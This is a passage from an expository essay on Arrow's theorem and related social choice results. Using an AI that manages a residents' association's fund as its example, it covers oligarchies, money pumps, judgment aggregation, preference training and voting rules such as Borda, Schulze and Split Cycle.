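An ordering has to be consistent about ties as well as strict preferences. If the panels are ranked above the reserve and the reserve is tied with the roof, the panels must be ranked above the roof. The second step of the proof relies on this. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed requiring consistency for strict preferences but not for ties.

In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper whose main result dates from 1969, Gibbard (2014) showed what follows if the group's indifference need not be transitive. Any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, leaving aside non-dictatorship, has a fixed set of people, the oligarchs, who determine the group's preferences. When they all strictly prefer one option to another, so does the group. When they disagree, the group is indifferent. Gibbard calls this a *liberum veto* oligarchy, and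 it includes dictatorship as the case with one oligarch.

If the association also wants to treat its members alike, all three must be oligarchs. In the four-option profile, it would then prefer the free account to the fee-charging one, because every member does, and be indifferent between every other pair. The roof would tie with both accounts even though the association prefers one account to the other. This is close to the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit would accept, except that they leave disputed pairs unranked instead of calling them ties.

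The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consistent strict preferences are enough for path independence, which is a gain because the AI could no longer change the result by grouping the options differently. It could also keep the association out of the account with the fee. But it would still have three options and no instruction about which to choose, and whoever broke the tie would make the decision.

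A group could weaken the requirement further and ban only cycles of strict preference. This still guarantees that at least one option on any finite list is unbeaten, but it also tends to give someone a veto. Suppose the association's rule treats all pairs alike and no member has a veto, so any two members can overrule the third. The cyclic profile then produces a cycle. The same can happen with a hundred members and a hundred options. Suppose each member ranks the options in the order of a circular list, starting at a different point. Exactly one member then objects to each step around the circle, so if ninety-nine members can always overrule one, the group's preferences form a cycle.

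In *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, Blau and Deb (1977) studied rules that treat all options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. They found that if no individual is ever indifferent, the veto characterises the rules without cycles. If individuals can be indifferent, these rules have a hierarchy of vetoes that includes everyone. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) did not require equal treatment of options, and showed that when there are more options than people, a rule without cycles must let somebody veto a minimum number of pairwise decisions.

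A large group choosing among few options can avoid giving any one member a veto. Suppose a hundred members rank three options, and ranking one option above another takes 67 votes. This rule can never produce a cycle. A cycle has three steps (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and each member can support at most two of them, so the steps can receive at most 200 votes in total, while a cycle would need 201. Any 34 members can block a ranking, but no smaller group can. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) proves impossibility results about such blocking groups without assuming that the options outnumber the people. If the group is an AI's principal, a veto that takes 34 members is much less of a problem than one held by a single member, although the AI would often find that no option had enough support to beat the others.

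### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that a rule fails for every profile, or even for many. The association had a consistent majority ordering once Member 2 moved the roof up one place.

Arrow's theorem is about group rankings, and it doesn't show that a group can't choose. Arrow assumed that a group would choose the highest-ranked option available. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility mainly to the combination of independence with *fixity*, the requirement that a single group preference relation, which doesn't depend on what is available, settles every choice. An association that only has to spend this year's money might do without fixity. It would need a procedure for choosing from this year's options, and that procedure might not fit any single ranking that also covered next year's.

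Arrow's term "dictator" can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. He is always in the majority, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he controls nothing. The example requires a restricted domain, in which Zelig never disagrees with both other members. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator must win even when everyone else disagrees, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

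### One profile or many

Independence compares a rule's results across different profiles, which some economists thought was a mistake. In 1952 Ian Little argued that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering, but there is no reason for it to bear any particular relation to the old one. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson also favoured working with one profile at a time. On this view, a society needs an ordering only for the preferences its members actually have.

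This is a fair point about a single decision. If the three residents have already told the AI their rankings, it is hard to see why the other 2,196 profiles should matter. But a rule built into an AI also has to work next year, when a new baby or a large electricity bill may have changed what the residents want. Arrow defended unrestricted domain on much the same grounds.

Other profiles can matter even when everyone's preferences are known. Serge Kolm suggested that preferences people might have had are relevant to justifying a procedure. A member who loses the vote may reasonably ask what the rule would have done if the positions had been reversed. An AI that works out people's rankings from their messages will also make some errors, so it is useful to know whether a small error would change the result.

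This supports unrestricted domain more than independence. Sen argued in 1977 that the dispute was about whether a rule's results for different profiles must be consistent in some way, not about whether the rule should handle more than one profile. The Borda count handles every profile, but its ranking of two options can change even when no voter changes how they rank those two. So someone designing a rule for an AI can accept that the rule must handle future preferences and still agree with Little about independence.

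In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem that apply within one profile. They replaced independence with a kind of neutrality, which requires the group to rank two pairs of options the same way if its members divide over both pairs in exactly the same way. Samuelson ridiculed this condition with an example about redistributing chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and then their fortunes are reversed. Each time, Paul wants some of Peter's money and Peter wants to keep it. Because the preferences are the same, neutrality requires the group to treat the two transfers alike, even though the first helps the poor at the expense of the rich and the second does the opposite.

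This reply works better for a person judging what is good for society than for a voting rule, which uses only the rankings. But the condition also prevents a rule from using the two options' positions in each member's full ranking, so the Borda count fails it despite treating all options alike. Anyone who rejects independence because it excludes this information has the same reason to reject the single-profile version.

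### Preference training and sampled populations

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to the people who rate a language model's answers, and concludes that no unique voting rule can train a model democratically while treating every rater equally. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because equal treatment is not one of Arrow's conditions. The Borda count treats every rater equally and produces a complete ranking of the answers. The only one of Arrow's conditions it fails is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

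In Mishra's example, 30 per cent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first places, so it wins under plurality voting, while output 1 wins if the raters drop output 3 and count again. The paper instead says that plurality voting selects output 1 and a majority rule selects output 2. Compared in pairs, the outputs form a cycle, since 55 per cent of raters prefer output 1 to output 2, 75 per cent prefer output 2 to output 3, and 70 per cent prefer output 3 to output 1. Mishra is still right that the choice of rule matters, and the paper's recommendation that developers publish the voting rule they use is a good one with or without the theorem.

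The stronger claim, that universal alignment through preference training is impossible, rests on a different theorem, which Sen proved in 1970. Sen considered decisions that are nobody else's business, such as the colour of one's own walls. No rule that works for every profile can respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over such a matter. Mishra illustrates this with two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and Rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. But the group could adopt Rater B's ranking and satisfy every requirement, so the example doesn't show the conflict in Sen's theorem. It would if Rater B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3. Rater A's say between 1 and 3 would then put 3 above 1, Rater B's say between 2 and 3 would put 2 above 3,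 and the raters' unanimous preference would put 1 above 2.

Sen's theorem is sound, but it is less damaging to AI than Mishra suggests. A model can give different users different answers, and Mishra recommends models aligned with narrower groups. Letting people control their own answers sometimes means overriding a unanimous preference when people care about what others read, but many people would accept that.

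*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends Arrow's theorem to AI more carefully. Developers can't ask everybody about everything, so they collect a sample in which some people give their views on some issues. Qiu asks whether a rule that works from such a sample can satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions that hold with a probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The rule must respect unanimity and independence in this sense. It must also converge: if the population isn't evenly split over two options, the rule must eventually settle on a ranking of them. The rule automatically satisfies non-dictatorship because it treats the people in the sample as interchangeable.

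With three or more options and no limits on the rankings the system can produce, no rule meets all these conditions. Qiu proves this by dividing the population into an odd number of equal blocs and giving everyone in a bloc the same ranking. As the sample grows, random variation disappears and Arrow's original problem remains. So hiring more raters can make a developer more certain of what the population prefers, but it can't resolve conflicts among those preferences.

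Qiu's second theorem allows for systems that can't produce every combination of rankings. A jury might refuse to punish a small burglary more harshly than a large one, and a trained model may have similar built-in tendencies. Qiu calls the ranking of X above Y *privileged* if, whenever the system could rank Y above X, it could also swap the two and leave everything else unchanged. If privileged rankings form a cycle through at least three options, the impossibility still holds. The proof uses another cyclic profile, with blocs of two-ninths, four-ninths and three-ninths of the population. One of the two smaller parts of a two-thirds majority is decisive, but neither contains half the population. Another bloc of the same size could then demand the opposite, and a rule that treats people as interchangeable would have to satisfy both.

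The converse is weaker. For any pattern of privileges without such a cycle, Qiu constructs at least one system that meets the conditions, but doesn't show that every system with that pattern can meet them. Qiu also doesn't measure the privileges of any actual language model, so it isn't clear whether the privileges in existing models form such a cycle.

The results are more encouraging for yes-or-no issues. Given a large enough sample, a majority rule comes close to maximising agreement with the population. Qiu gives preference training as an example, since raters usually compare two answers at a time. But if a reward model has to score each answer, comparisons between three answers to the same prompt are not separate issues, because scores can't form a cycle. Qiu's majority rule deals with this by choosing the permitted combination that agrees with the most judgments. In the association's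 cyclic profile, the three members' own rankings tie for first place, each agreeing with five of the nine pairwise judgments. Any further judgment about the reserve could break that tie and so decide whether the roof ranks above the panels.

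## Whether an AI's principal needs a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem counts against voting only if a group needs a consistent ranking of its options. Premise 1 of the objection is that an AI can serve a principal only if the principal has such a ranking. One reason for thinking so is that a group without one has no preferences, so there is nobody for the AI to serve. Another is that such a group's decisions are arbitrary and carry no authority. A more practical reason is that an AI serving such a group would waste the group's money by following first one majority and then another.

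### Whether a group has preferences at all

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had judged groups by a standard that applies only to persons. He and Gordon Tullock repeated the point in "Individual Rationality in Social Choice", a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They held that only individuals choose, and that a collective result comes from applying a rule people have agreed on to their separate choices. They saw no reason to expect these results to form an orderly pattern, or to think better of a rule if they did, unless society is a kind of organism.

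On this view, nothing has gone wrong when the majorities in the residents' association form a cycle. Each resident has an ordering, and the three have agreed on a way to settle their differences. That answers premise 1, but it also means the AI would have three principals and an agreed procedure instead of one composite principal. If the procedure gave an unclear result, the AI couldn't ask what the association wanted, because only its members want anything.

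Buchanan even welcomed cycles. Econlib (2013) quotes a later essay in which he wrote that a stable result under majority rule would mean "the permanent imposition of the majority's will on the outvoted minority". If majorities keep changing, the losers of one vote can win the next. The association could repair the roof this year, install panels next year and save the year after, so each member would get their favourite once. This works well for a yearly budget but badly for decisions that are expensive to undo, because a new majority could abandon the roof repair halfway, which would help no one.

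Arrow first argued that a group needs an ordering because its choices should reflect rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave a different reason in the second edition of his book, after Buchanan's criticism. An ordering makes the final choice independent of the path the group takes to it. This reason doesn't depend on groups having minds. Member 1 could complain that the order of the votes had deprived the building of its roof, and the complaint would make sense even if the association were only three people and a rule. But path independence requires consistency only in strict preferences, so it supports something weaker than premise 1.

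Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as goals, values or norms. Suppose Member 2 always hires the second-cheapest roofer, on the theory that the cheapest cuts corners. Member 2 then chooses a roofer who charges 5,000 euros over one who charges 4,000, but picks the 4,000-euro roofer when a third offers to do the job for 3,000. If we saw only the choices, this would look like an unexplained reversal. For a group, it's unclear whose goals or norms we should refer to.

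That gives Buchanan some support, but Sen's main formal result counts against him. It extends Arrow's theorem to a version that doesn't require any internal consistency in the group's choices, so a group can't avoid the impossibility just by giving up the idea that it should choose as a rational person would.

A group could also count as an agent if treating it as one rational, goal-directed actor successfully predicts its behaviour, which is the test Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Anything can pass this test if it is treated as an agent that values every outcome equally, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

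To test this idea, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and its citizens took account of what the other countries were doing. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Under median voting, where the middle proposal wins, the predictions had 89 per cent less error than a baseline that assumed nothing would change. The reduction was 95 per cent under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people report how much each outcome is worth to them and pay for the costs their reports impose on others. When each country instead let a randomly drawn citizen decide, the predictions were 9 per cent worse than the baseline, presumably in part because nobody could have predicted the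 draw.

So the same people can resemble a single agent more or less closely, depending on how they vote. But the simulation was an easy test for voting, because each citizen had one ideal level of pollution and liked other levels less the farther they were from it, which rules out cycles. The residents' preferences do form a cycle, so even an observer who knew everyone's ranking couldn't predict the association's choice without also knowing the order of the votes.

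### Whether the results mean anything

The political scientist William Riker thought that social choice theory undermined the idea of a popular will. His 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism* defined populism as the view that the will of the people should be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law, as the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* explains. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes Riker's verdict that populism fails "merely because it is empty". An AI that treats a vote as its principal applies the first half of populism on a small scale, so if voting reveals no will, the AI has nothing to obey.

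Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, discusses two of the phenomena behind this verdict, majority cycles and results that change with the voting method even when nobody's preferences change. Riker also argued that people can exploit cycles without anyone noticing, so observers can't tell manipulated results from honest ones and therefore can't interpret either kind. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* objects that this argument shows little more than that manipulation is logically possible.

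An AI running a small vote is also better informed than Riker's observers, because it can use everyone's full ranking to check for a cycle. It would have more trouble finding out whether the members ranked the options honestly.

Even when the members' preferences form a cycle, they rule out some options. In the four-option example, the AI's choice among the roof, the panels and the free account would be arbitrary, but the AI would respect everything the members agree on as long as it avoided the fee-charging account.

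Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) re-examines Riker's historical examples of cycles, including the election of Lincoln, and argues that the cycles did not occur. *Can Populism Be Defended?*, a review, finds the book powerful on this point but less convincing about where Riker's theory goes wrong. That matters for an AI because a record of few cycles in past legislatures would be only modest reassurance about votes on new kinds of question.

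Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn had challenged the theory itself in 1986. They treated votes as evidence of what a group ought to do, much as jurors' votes are evidence of guilt. On this view, results that depend partly on procedure may be weak evidence without being meaningless. They also argued that Riker's claim undermines the liberalism he preferred. His liberalism requires little of voting beyond the power to remove officials, but if votes meant nothing, voters would be no more likely to remove bad officials than good ones.

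An AI could work on Riker's liberal model too. It would manage the fund as it saw fit, and the residents could vote to dismiss it. Coleman and Ferejohn's criticism has less force here, since a vote to keep or dismiss one AI has only two options and can't produce a cycle. But the residents would have much less control than if they chose between the roof and the panels themselves. After a dismissal, they might also have several replacements to choose from, which would make a cycle possible.

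### Paying to go round in a circle

The practical argument for premise 1 uses a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together return someone to the starting point with less money. Suppose the association has signed a contract to repair the roof, and a broker offers to change the plan for 100 euros per change. The members have the cyclic rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and 100 euros is too little to change anyone's mind.

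| Offer | Votes in favour | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the roof for the reserve | Members 2 and 3 | 100 euros |
| Swap the reserve for the panels | Members 1 and 2 | 200 euros |
| Swap the panels for the roof | Members 1 and 3 | 300 euros |

If the AI carries out each decision, the association ends up with its original roofing contract and 300 euros less. Each member voted for two of the swaps, yet all three would rather have refused every offer. Even without a dishonest broker, an AI that asked every month whether the members would like a different plan could spend the fund on cancellation fees.

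The example assumes that the offers keep coming, that holding another vote costs nothing, and that the members vote on each offer without considering earlier or later ones. Suppose instead that the members know about all three offers and that rejecting one ends the series. They can see that accepting the panels would lead back to the roof. Members 2 and 3 prefer the reserve to the roof, so the association stops at the reserve after paying one fee. A majority considers that fee worth paying to get out of the contract.

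A more persistent broker can get round this. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump in 2000 that works on a single person with cyclic preferences who looks ahead, and it works on the association as well. The broker will come exactly three times, whatever the members decide, and will always offer the option that beats their current plan. The members reason backwards:

- On the third visit they will accept, because no further offers can follow.
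- On the second visit, accepting means moving two steps round the cycle by the end, and refusing means moving one. The option two steps ahead always beats the option one step ahead, so they will accept.
- On the first visit, refusing therefore leads to the panels and two fees, while accepting leads to the roof and three fees. Members 1 and 3 prefer the roof, so they accept.

The association again pays 300 euros for the contract it already had, though this time everyone foresaw it. The setter in Ali and colleagues' model exploits the members in much the same way. In both cases, the members need a way to bind themselves in advance.

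An AI could offer limited protection by keeping a list of the plans the association had given up and refusing any swap to something that every member ranked below one of them. This would block the final swap, because everyone prefers the original contract to the same contract with 300 euros gone. But the association would still be left with the panels, having already paid two fees.

Binding decisions would work better. If the members vote once and can't reopen the question until next year, the broker has nothing to sell. But they also can't respond if the leak gets worse in March. They could make an exception for new information, but then somebody has to judge what counts as new, and an AI that judged this alone would regain much of the power over the agenda that the rule was meant to remove.

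The association could also allow reversals but require a larger majority for them. Each swap in the table had the support of two-thirds of the members, so with three options the threshold has to be higher than that. The counting argument that showed that 67 votes out of a hundred are enough for three options also works for longer cycles. With *k* options, ruling out every cycle takes a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters, so with ten options it has to be above 90 per cent. Such a rule strongly favours whatever the group chooses first, so the order of the first round of votes matters more.

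These protections keep a cycle in the members' preferences from becoming a cycle of decisions, though none of them gives the association an ordering. Legislatures do something similar when their rules limit how often a question can come back. The money pump is a good reason for an AI not to obey each new majority as it forms, but a much weaker reason to think the AI can't serve the association.

### Committees in which everyone has a veto

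With three members, a threshold above two-thirds requires unanimity, so the current plan stands unless everyone wants to change it. Members of Gibbard's oligarchies also had vetoes, but a disagreement among them counted as a tie instead of leaving the current plan in place.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once argued that nobody can pump money out of such a committee, even though it has no ordering. Every swap has to be an improvement according to each member's ranking, fee included, so no series of swaps can bring any member back to the starting point with less money.

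The committee's preferences are nevertheless *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between the roof and the free account, adding ten euros to the account would make it prefer the account. But even with the extra ten euros, Member 1 would veto a move from the roof to the account, and Members 2 and 3 would veto a move the other way. Wentworth also argued for the converse, that any preferences without cycles, however incomplete, match those of some committee that requires unanimity. If this is right, a principal can avoid self-defeating trades without having an ordering, and the practical case for premise 1 fails.

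Wentworth later withdrew part of the argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) credits Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with persuading him that a committee with vetoes passes up gains that all its members would welcome. The post's example is two friends choosing pizza toppings, but the association's four options illustrate the point equally well.

Suppose the association is equally likely to start with its money in the fee-charging account or with a roofing contract, and will receive at most one offer. If it starts with the money in the account, there is a 40 per cent chance that a roofer offers to take the job. If it starts with the contract, there is an 80 per cent chance that the roofer offers to cancel it and return the money to the free account. Under unanimity the members would reject either offer. Members 2 and 3 would block the roofing job because they would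 rather save than repair the roof, and Member 1 would block the cancellation because he or she won't give the roof up.

Now suppose the members agree beforehand that Members 2 and 3 will not veto a roofing contract, and that Member 1 will let a coin toss decide whether to allow a cancellation.

| Final result | With vetoes | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-charging account | 50% | 30% |
| Roof | 50% | 50% |
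| Free account | 0% | 20% |

The chance of repairing the roof stays the same, and a 20 per cent chance of the fee-charging account becomes a 20 per cent chance of the free one. All three members prefer this. Without the coin, the chance of repairing the roof would fall to 30 per cent, and Member 1 might reject the deal.

*Why Not Subagents?* generalises from cases like this one. Suppose a committee prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. Its members can then gain by agreeing to fill in the missing preferences, at random if necessary. Once no such gains remain, the committee acts as if it had a utility function. This would restore a weaker form of premise 1, that a group doesn't need an ordering but does better with one.

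The post presents the argument as an intuitive sketch and points out several weaknesses. The members need to agree on how likely the offers are. If Member 1 expected many more cancellations than the others did, no deal might suit everyone. Bargaining can also break down. Soares accepts that the members' utility functions alone don't determine how to share the gains, so the members also need some idea of what each of them considers fair. And Arrow wanted a rule that derives an ordering from the members' rankings alone, which a bargain and a coin toss do not provide. But the post suggests that a third party could earn a fee for arranging such agreements, and an AI that already managed the fund would be well placed to propose them.

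The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions the starting point of this debate. He argues that the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite do not exist. Such theorems would prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have chosen. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, proved that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Their theorem doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. Showing that requires a money-pump argument, which relies on further assumptions.

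The usual money pump against incomplete preferences has two steps. If the association chose arbitrarily whenever it had no preference, instead of keeping its current plan, it could swap the free account for the roof, and then the roof for the fee-charging account, which everyone ranks below the free account. Under Thornley's remedy, the association would never choose anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. It would therefore refuse the second swap. Refusing would not go against its preferences, because it never preferred the fee-charging account to the roof.

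This defence works for gaps in a group's preferences but not for cycles. Thornley's proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the association applies the policy to its majority preferences and has just swapped the roof for the reserve. It must now refuse the panels, because it has turned down the roof, which a majority prefers to the panels. But a majority also prefers the panels to the reserve, so refusing them goes against a majority preference. The association loses only one fee this way, so the members may consider the policy worthwhile, but the AI can't defend it as doing what the majority prefers.

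Avoiding losses doesn't secure the gain in the table either. The members still need an agreement to get it, and for a small association it may not be worth the trouble of negotiating. A more ordinary problem with vetoes is that one member can keep the current plan in place even when the roof is leaking.

### Obeying each decision as it comes

A defender of voting could say that an AI needs only instructions, and that each vote provides one, so the AI doesn't need to know what the group prefers. On this view, the AI should carry out whatever the members decide without trying to answer questions about their collective will.

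This reply works for a single decision, but several decisions can conflict even if each is a simple yes or no. Suppose that a few years later the fund could pay for a new boiler (X), a bicycle shed (Y) or both, although paying for both would empty it. The AI puts three motions to the members:

| | Fund the boiler | Fund the shed | Don't fund both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
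| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

Each member's votes are consistent. Member 1 wants only the boiler, Member 2 wants only the shed, and Member 3 wants both. But a majority passes each of three motions, to fund the boiler, to fund the shed and not to fund both. An AI that only obeys the vote can't carry out all three.

The AI could follow the most recent instruction whenever two conflict, but then the outcome depends on the order of the motions. If the members first vote to ban funding both projects, the later votes override the ban and the association gets both. If they pass the ban last, the AI has to cancel one of the projects, and the vote doesn't determine which.

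Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, when propositions are logically connected like those in the example, no rule that meets three conditions always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments. The conditions are that the rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all members alike, and decides every proposition in the same way, based only on the members' judgments on that proposition.

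In the example, each motion has two votes in favour and one against, so a rule of this kind must either accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is contradictory, and so is rejecting them all, because rejecting the first two means funding neither project, while rejecting the ban means funding both.

A Condorcet cycle is an example of the same problem. The members can vote on whether the roof is better than the panels, the panels better than the reserve, and the reserve better than the roof. A majority accepts each claim, but no ordering makes all three true. List and Franz Dietrich later derived Arrow's theorem, for strict orderings, from a theorem about judgments.

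In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argued that a group can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that it acts on, but that it can't form them by taking a majority vote on each proposition separately. To stay consistent, it must sometimes adopt a judgment that most of its members reject. This is a direct reply to Buchanan. On their account, a group can meet standards of rationality if its procedure is suitable, and whether the residents' association is an agent depends partly on how it handles results like the one in the table.

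The same difficulty arises when people approve an AI's rules one at a time. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers trained a model on a list of proposals with broad support, but participants did not vote on the list as a whole.

Suppose voters consider three rules: the AI should always tell the truth, it should never upset a distressed user, and it should never refuse to answer a distressed user. If a distressed user asks a question whose true answer is upsetting, the AI can follow any two of these rules but not all three. A different third of the voters might reject each rule because of this conflict, and every rule would still pass with two-thirds of the vote.

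A higher threshold helps, by the same arithmetic as for reversals. If everyone votes on every rule and each person's answers are consistent, three rules that can't all hold together can't each get more than two-thirds of the vote. But ten such rules could all pass a 90 per cent threshold. The calculation also fails when different people vote on different statements, as in the 2023 project, where each participant saw only a small share of the proposals. Even two contradictory rules could then pass, each approved by the people who happened to see it.

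Rules that most people like probably seldom contradict each other outright. They are much more likely to conflict only in particular cases, as with the distressed user, and the training method doesn't reveal these conflicts. In Anthropic's original version of constitutional training, a model compares two answers using one principle drawn at random from the list. If the principles conflict, the training continues, and the model learns some compromise between them. That compromise depends on the number of principles of each kind and on how the organisers worded them, even though the participants never voted on either. Later projects that assemble rules from separate approvals have the same problem unless they also ask people about the conflicts.

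List and Pettit describe a procedure for keeping a group's judgments consistent. The group takes a provisional vote on each proposition and checks the result against what it has already accepted. If they conflict, the members decide which judgment to give up. An AI could do the checking and tell the association that it had approved the boiler, the shed and a ban on funding both. The members would then have to choose between the boiler alone, the shed alone and both together, and their majority preferences among these options could form a cycle again.

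## Voting rules whose results depend on the options listed

The most common response to Arrow's theorem is to keep the consistent ranking and give up independence, as the Borda count does. It ranks options by their points, so it can't produce a cycle. But whether the roof ranks above the panels can depend on which other options are listed, and in the residents' association the AI may be the one writing the list.

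### A worse copy of the panels

Suppose the association lets two tenants vote alongside the three owners, and nobody wants to keep the money in reserve this year. The owners prefer the roof (A) and the tenants prefer the panels (B), so the roof wins 3–2. Before the vote, however, the AI drafts a third option (C), which is the same set of panels from an installer who charges more. The owners now rank the options ABC and the tenants rank them BCA. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the Borda count comes out like this:

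| | Three owners (ABC) | Two tenants (BCA) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Panels | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Dearer panels | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The panels win, although a majority still prefers the roof and everyone ranks the new quote below the old one. Adding the new quote gives the panels five extra points, because all five voters rank them above it, but gives the roof only three, because the tenants rank the roof last.

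If every voter ranks the copies directly below the original, *k* copies can overturn any majority for the roof smaller than (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). One copy is enough against a majority of less than two-thirds, and nine are enough against a majority of 90 per cent. The AI could make the tenants win by accident if it asked ten installers and one roofer for quotes and listed all the replies.

Voting theorists call the two solar quotes *clones*, because no voter ranks anything between them. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding a clone should never change whether some other option wins. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, breaks this rule in the opposite direction. Clones divide their supporters, so a second solar quote would hurt the panels. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, illustrate this with the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush beat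 Al Gore by 537 votes and Ralph Nader received 97,488. If every voter had ranked Gore and Nader next to each other, the two would have been clones, and Gore would have won without Nader in the race.

Instant runoff resists clones, but adding other candidates can still change which of the existing candidates wins. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Of 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, then the Democrat; 29 rank the Democrat first, then the Progressive; and 34 rank the Progressive first, then the Democrat. The Democrat would beat either rival head to head, by 66–34 against the Progressive and 63–37 against the Republican. But the Democrat has the fewest first places, so instant runoff eliminates the Democrat and elects the Progressive. Without the Republican on the ballot, the Democrat would win.

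### Breaking a cycle at its weakest point

Another family of rules uses the head-to-head results and always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one. Under these rules, the more expensive quote would not change the result for the five voters above, because the roof beats both sets of panels. When the majorities form a cycle and no option beats all the others, there is no Condorcet winner to choose, and the rules need another way to pick.

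Suppose the association has nine members and C is the reserve again. Four members rank the options ABC, three rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. The panels beat the reserve 7–2, the roof beats the panels 6–3, and the reserve beats the roof 5–4. Three well-known rules, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle, all set aside the narrowest result, the reserve's 5–4 win over the roof. The roof loses no other comparison, so it wins.

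With four options they can disagree. Let the association grow to thirteen members and add a new front door (D). Five members rank the options ABCD, and two each rank them BCDA, CBDA, DBAC and DACB. Every option now loses to at least one other:

| Majority | Votes |
|---|---|
| Panels over reserve | 9–4 |
| Panels over door | 9–4 |
| Roof over reserve | 9–4 |
| Reserve over door | 9–4 |
| Door over roof | 8–5 |
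| Roof over panels | 7–6 |

Ranked pairs (Tideman's rule) goes down this list from the widest majority to the narrowest and keeps each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It keeps the four 9–4 results but skips the door's win over the roof, because the kept results already rank the roof above the reserve and the reserve above the door. It then keeps the roof's win over the panels, which completes no cycle. The final ranking is roof, panels, reserve, door.

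The Schulze rule, which Holliday and Pacuit call Beat Path, compares chains of majority wins, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest win. The panels beat the door 9–4 and the door beats the roof 8–5, so a chain of strength 8–5 leads from the panels to the roof. The only chain from the roof to the panels is the roof's direct 7–6 win. Because 8–5 is stronger, the panels rank above the roof. They also rank above the other two options, so the association buys panels.

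Split Cycle finds the narrowest majority in each cycle and drops all of these majorities at once. There are three cycles here. In two of them, the narrowest majority is the roof's 7–6 win over the panels. In the third, the roof beats the reserve, the reserve beats the door, and the door beats the roof, with the door's 8–5 win over the roof the narrowest. After both results are dropped, nothing defeats the roof or the panels, so the association still needs a tiebreaker. Split Cycle always leaves at least one option undefeated because the remaining defeats can't form a cycle. If they did, Split Cycle would already have dropped the narrowest majority in it.

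Holliday and Pacuit, who proposed Split Cycle, object to chains like the one Schulze uses. It would be hard to explain to the roof's supporters why the panels, which lost to the roof, should eliminate it because of how each did against the door. But an AI that has to hire somebody might prefer a rule that picks a single winner. Holliday and Pacuit suggest choosing at random or holding a run-off, which the roof would win 7–6 if the same people voted the same way.

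The Copeland rule ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, and adding a clone, or near-copy, of one option can change the result. In the three-member cycle (ABC, BCA, CAB), all three options tie with one win each. If the AI adds a more expensive solar quote, the roof and the original panels have two wins each and the reserve still has one, so the reserve is no longer tied for first.

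The table compares the five rules. Holliday and Pacuit call an added option a *spoiler* if it makes the previous winner lose, even though the added option loses to that winner head to head and doesn't win the vote itself.

| | Resists clones | Resists spoilers | Ranking an option first never makes it lose | Ties are rare in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | No | Yes | No | No |
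| Ranked pairs | Yes, with a suitable tiebreaker | No | No | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The third column shows whether someone can harm their favourite by turning up to vote. Under ranked pairs and Schulze, an extra voter who ranks the roof first can occasionally cause the roof to lose.

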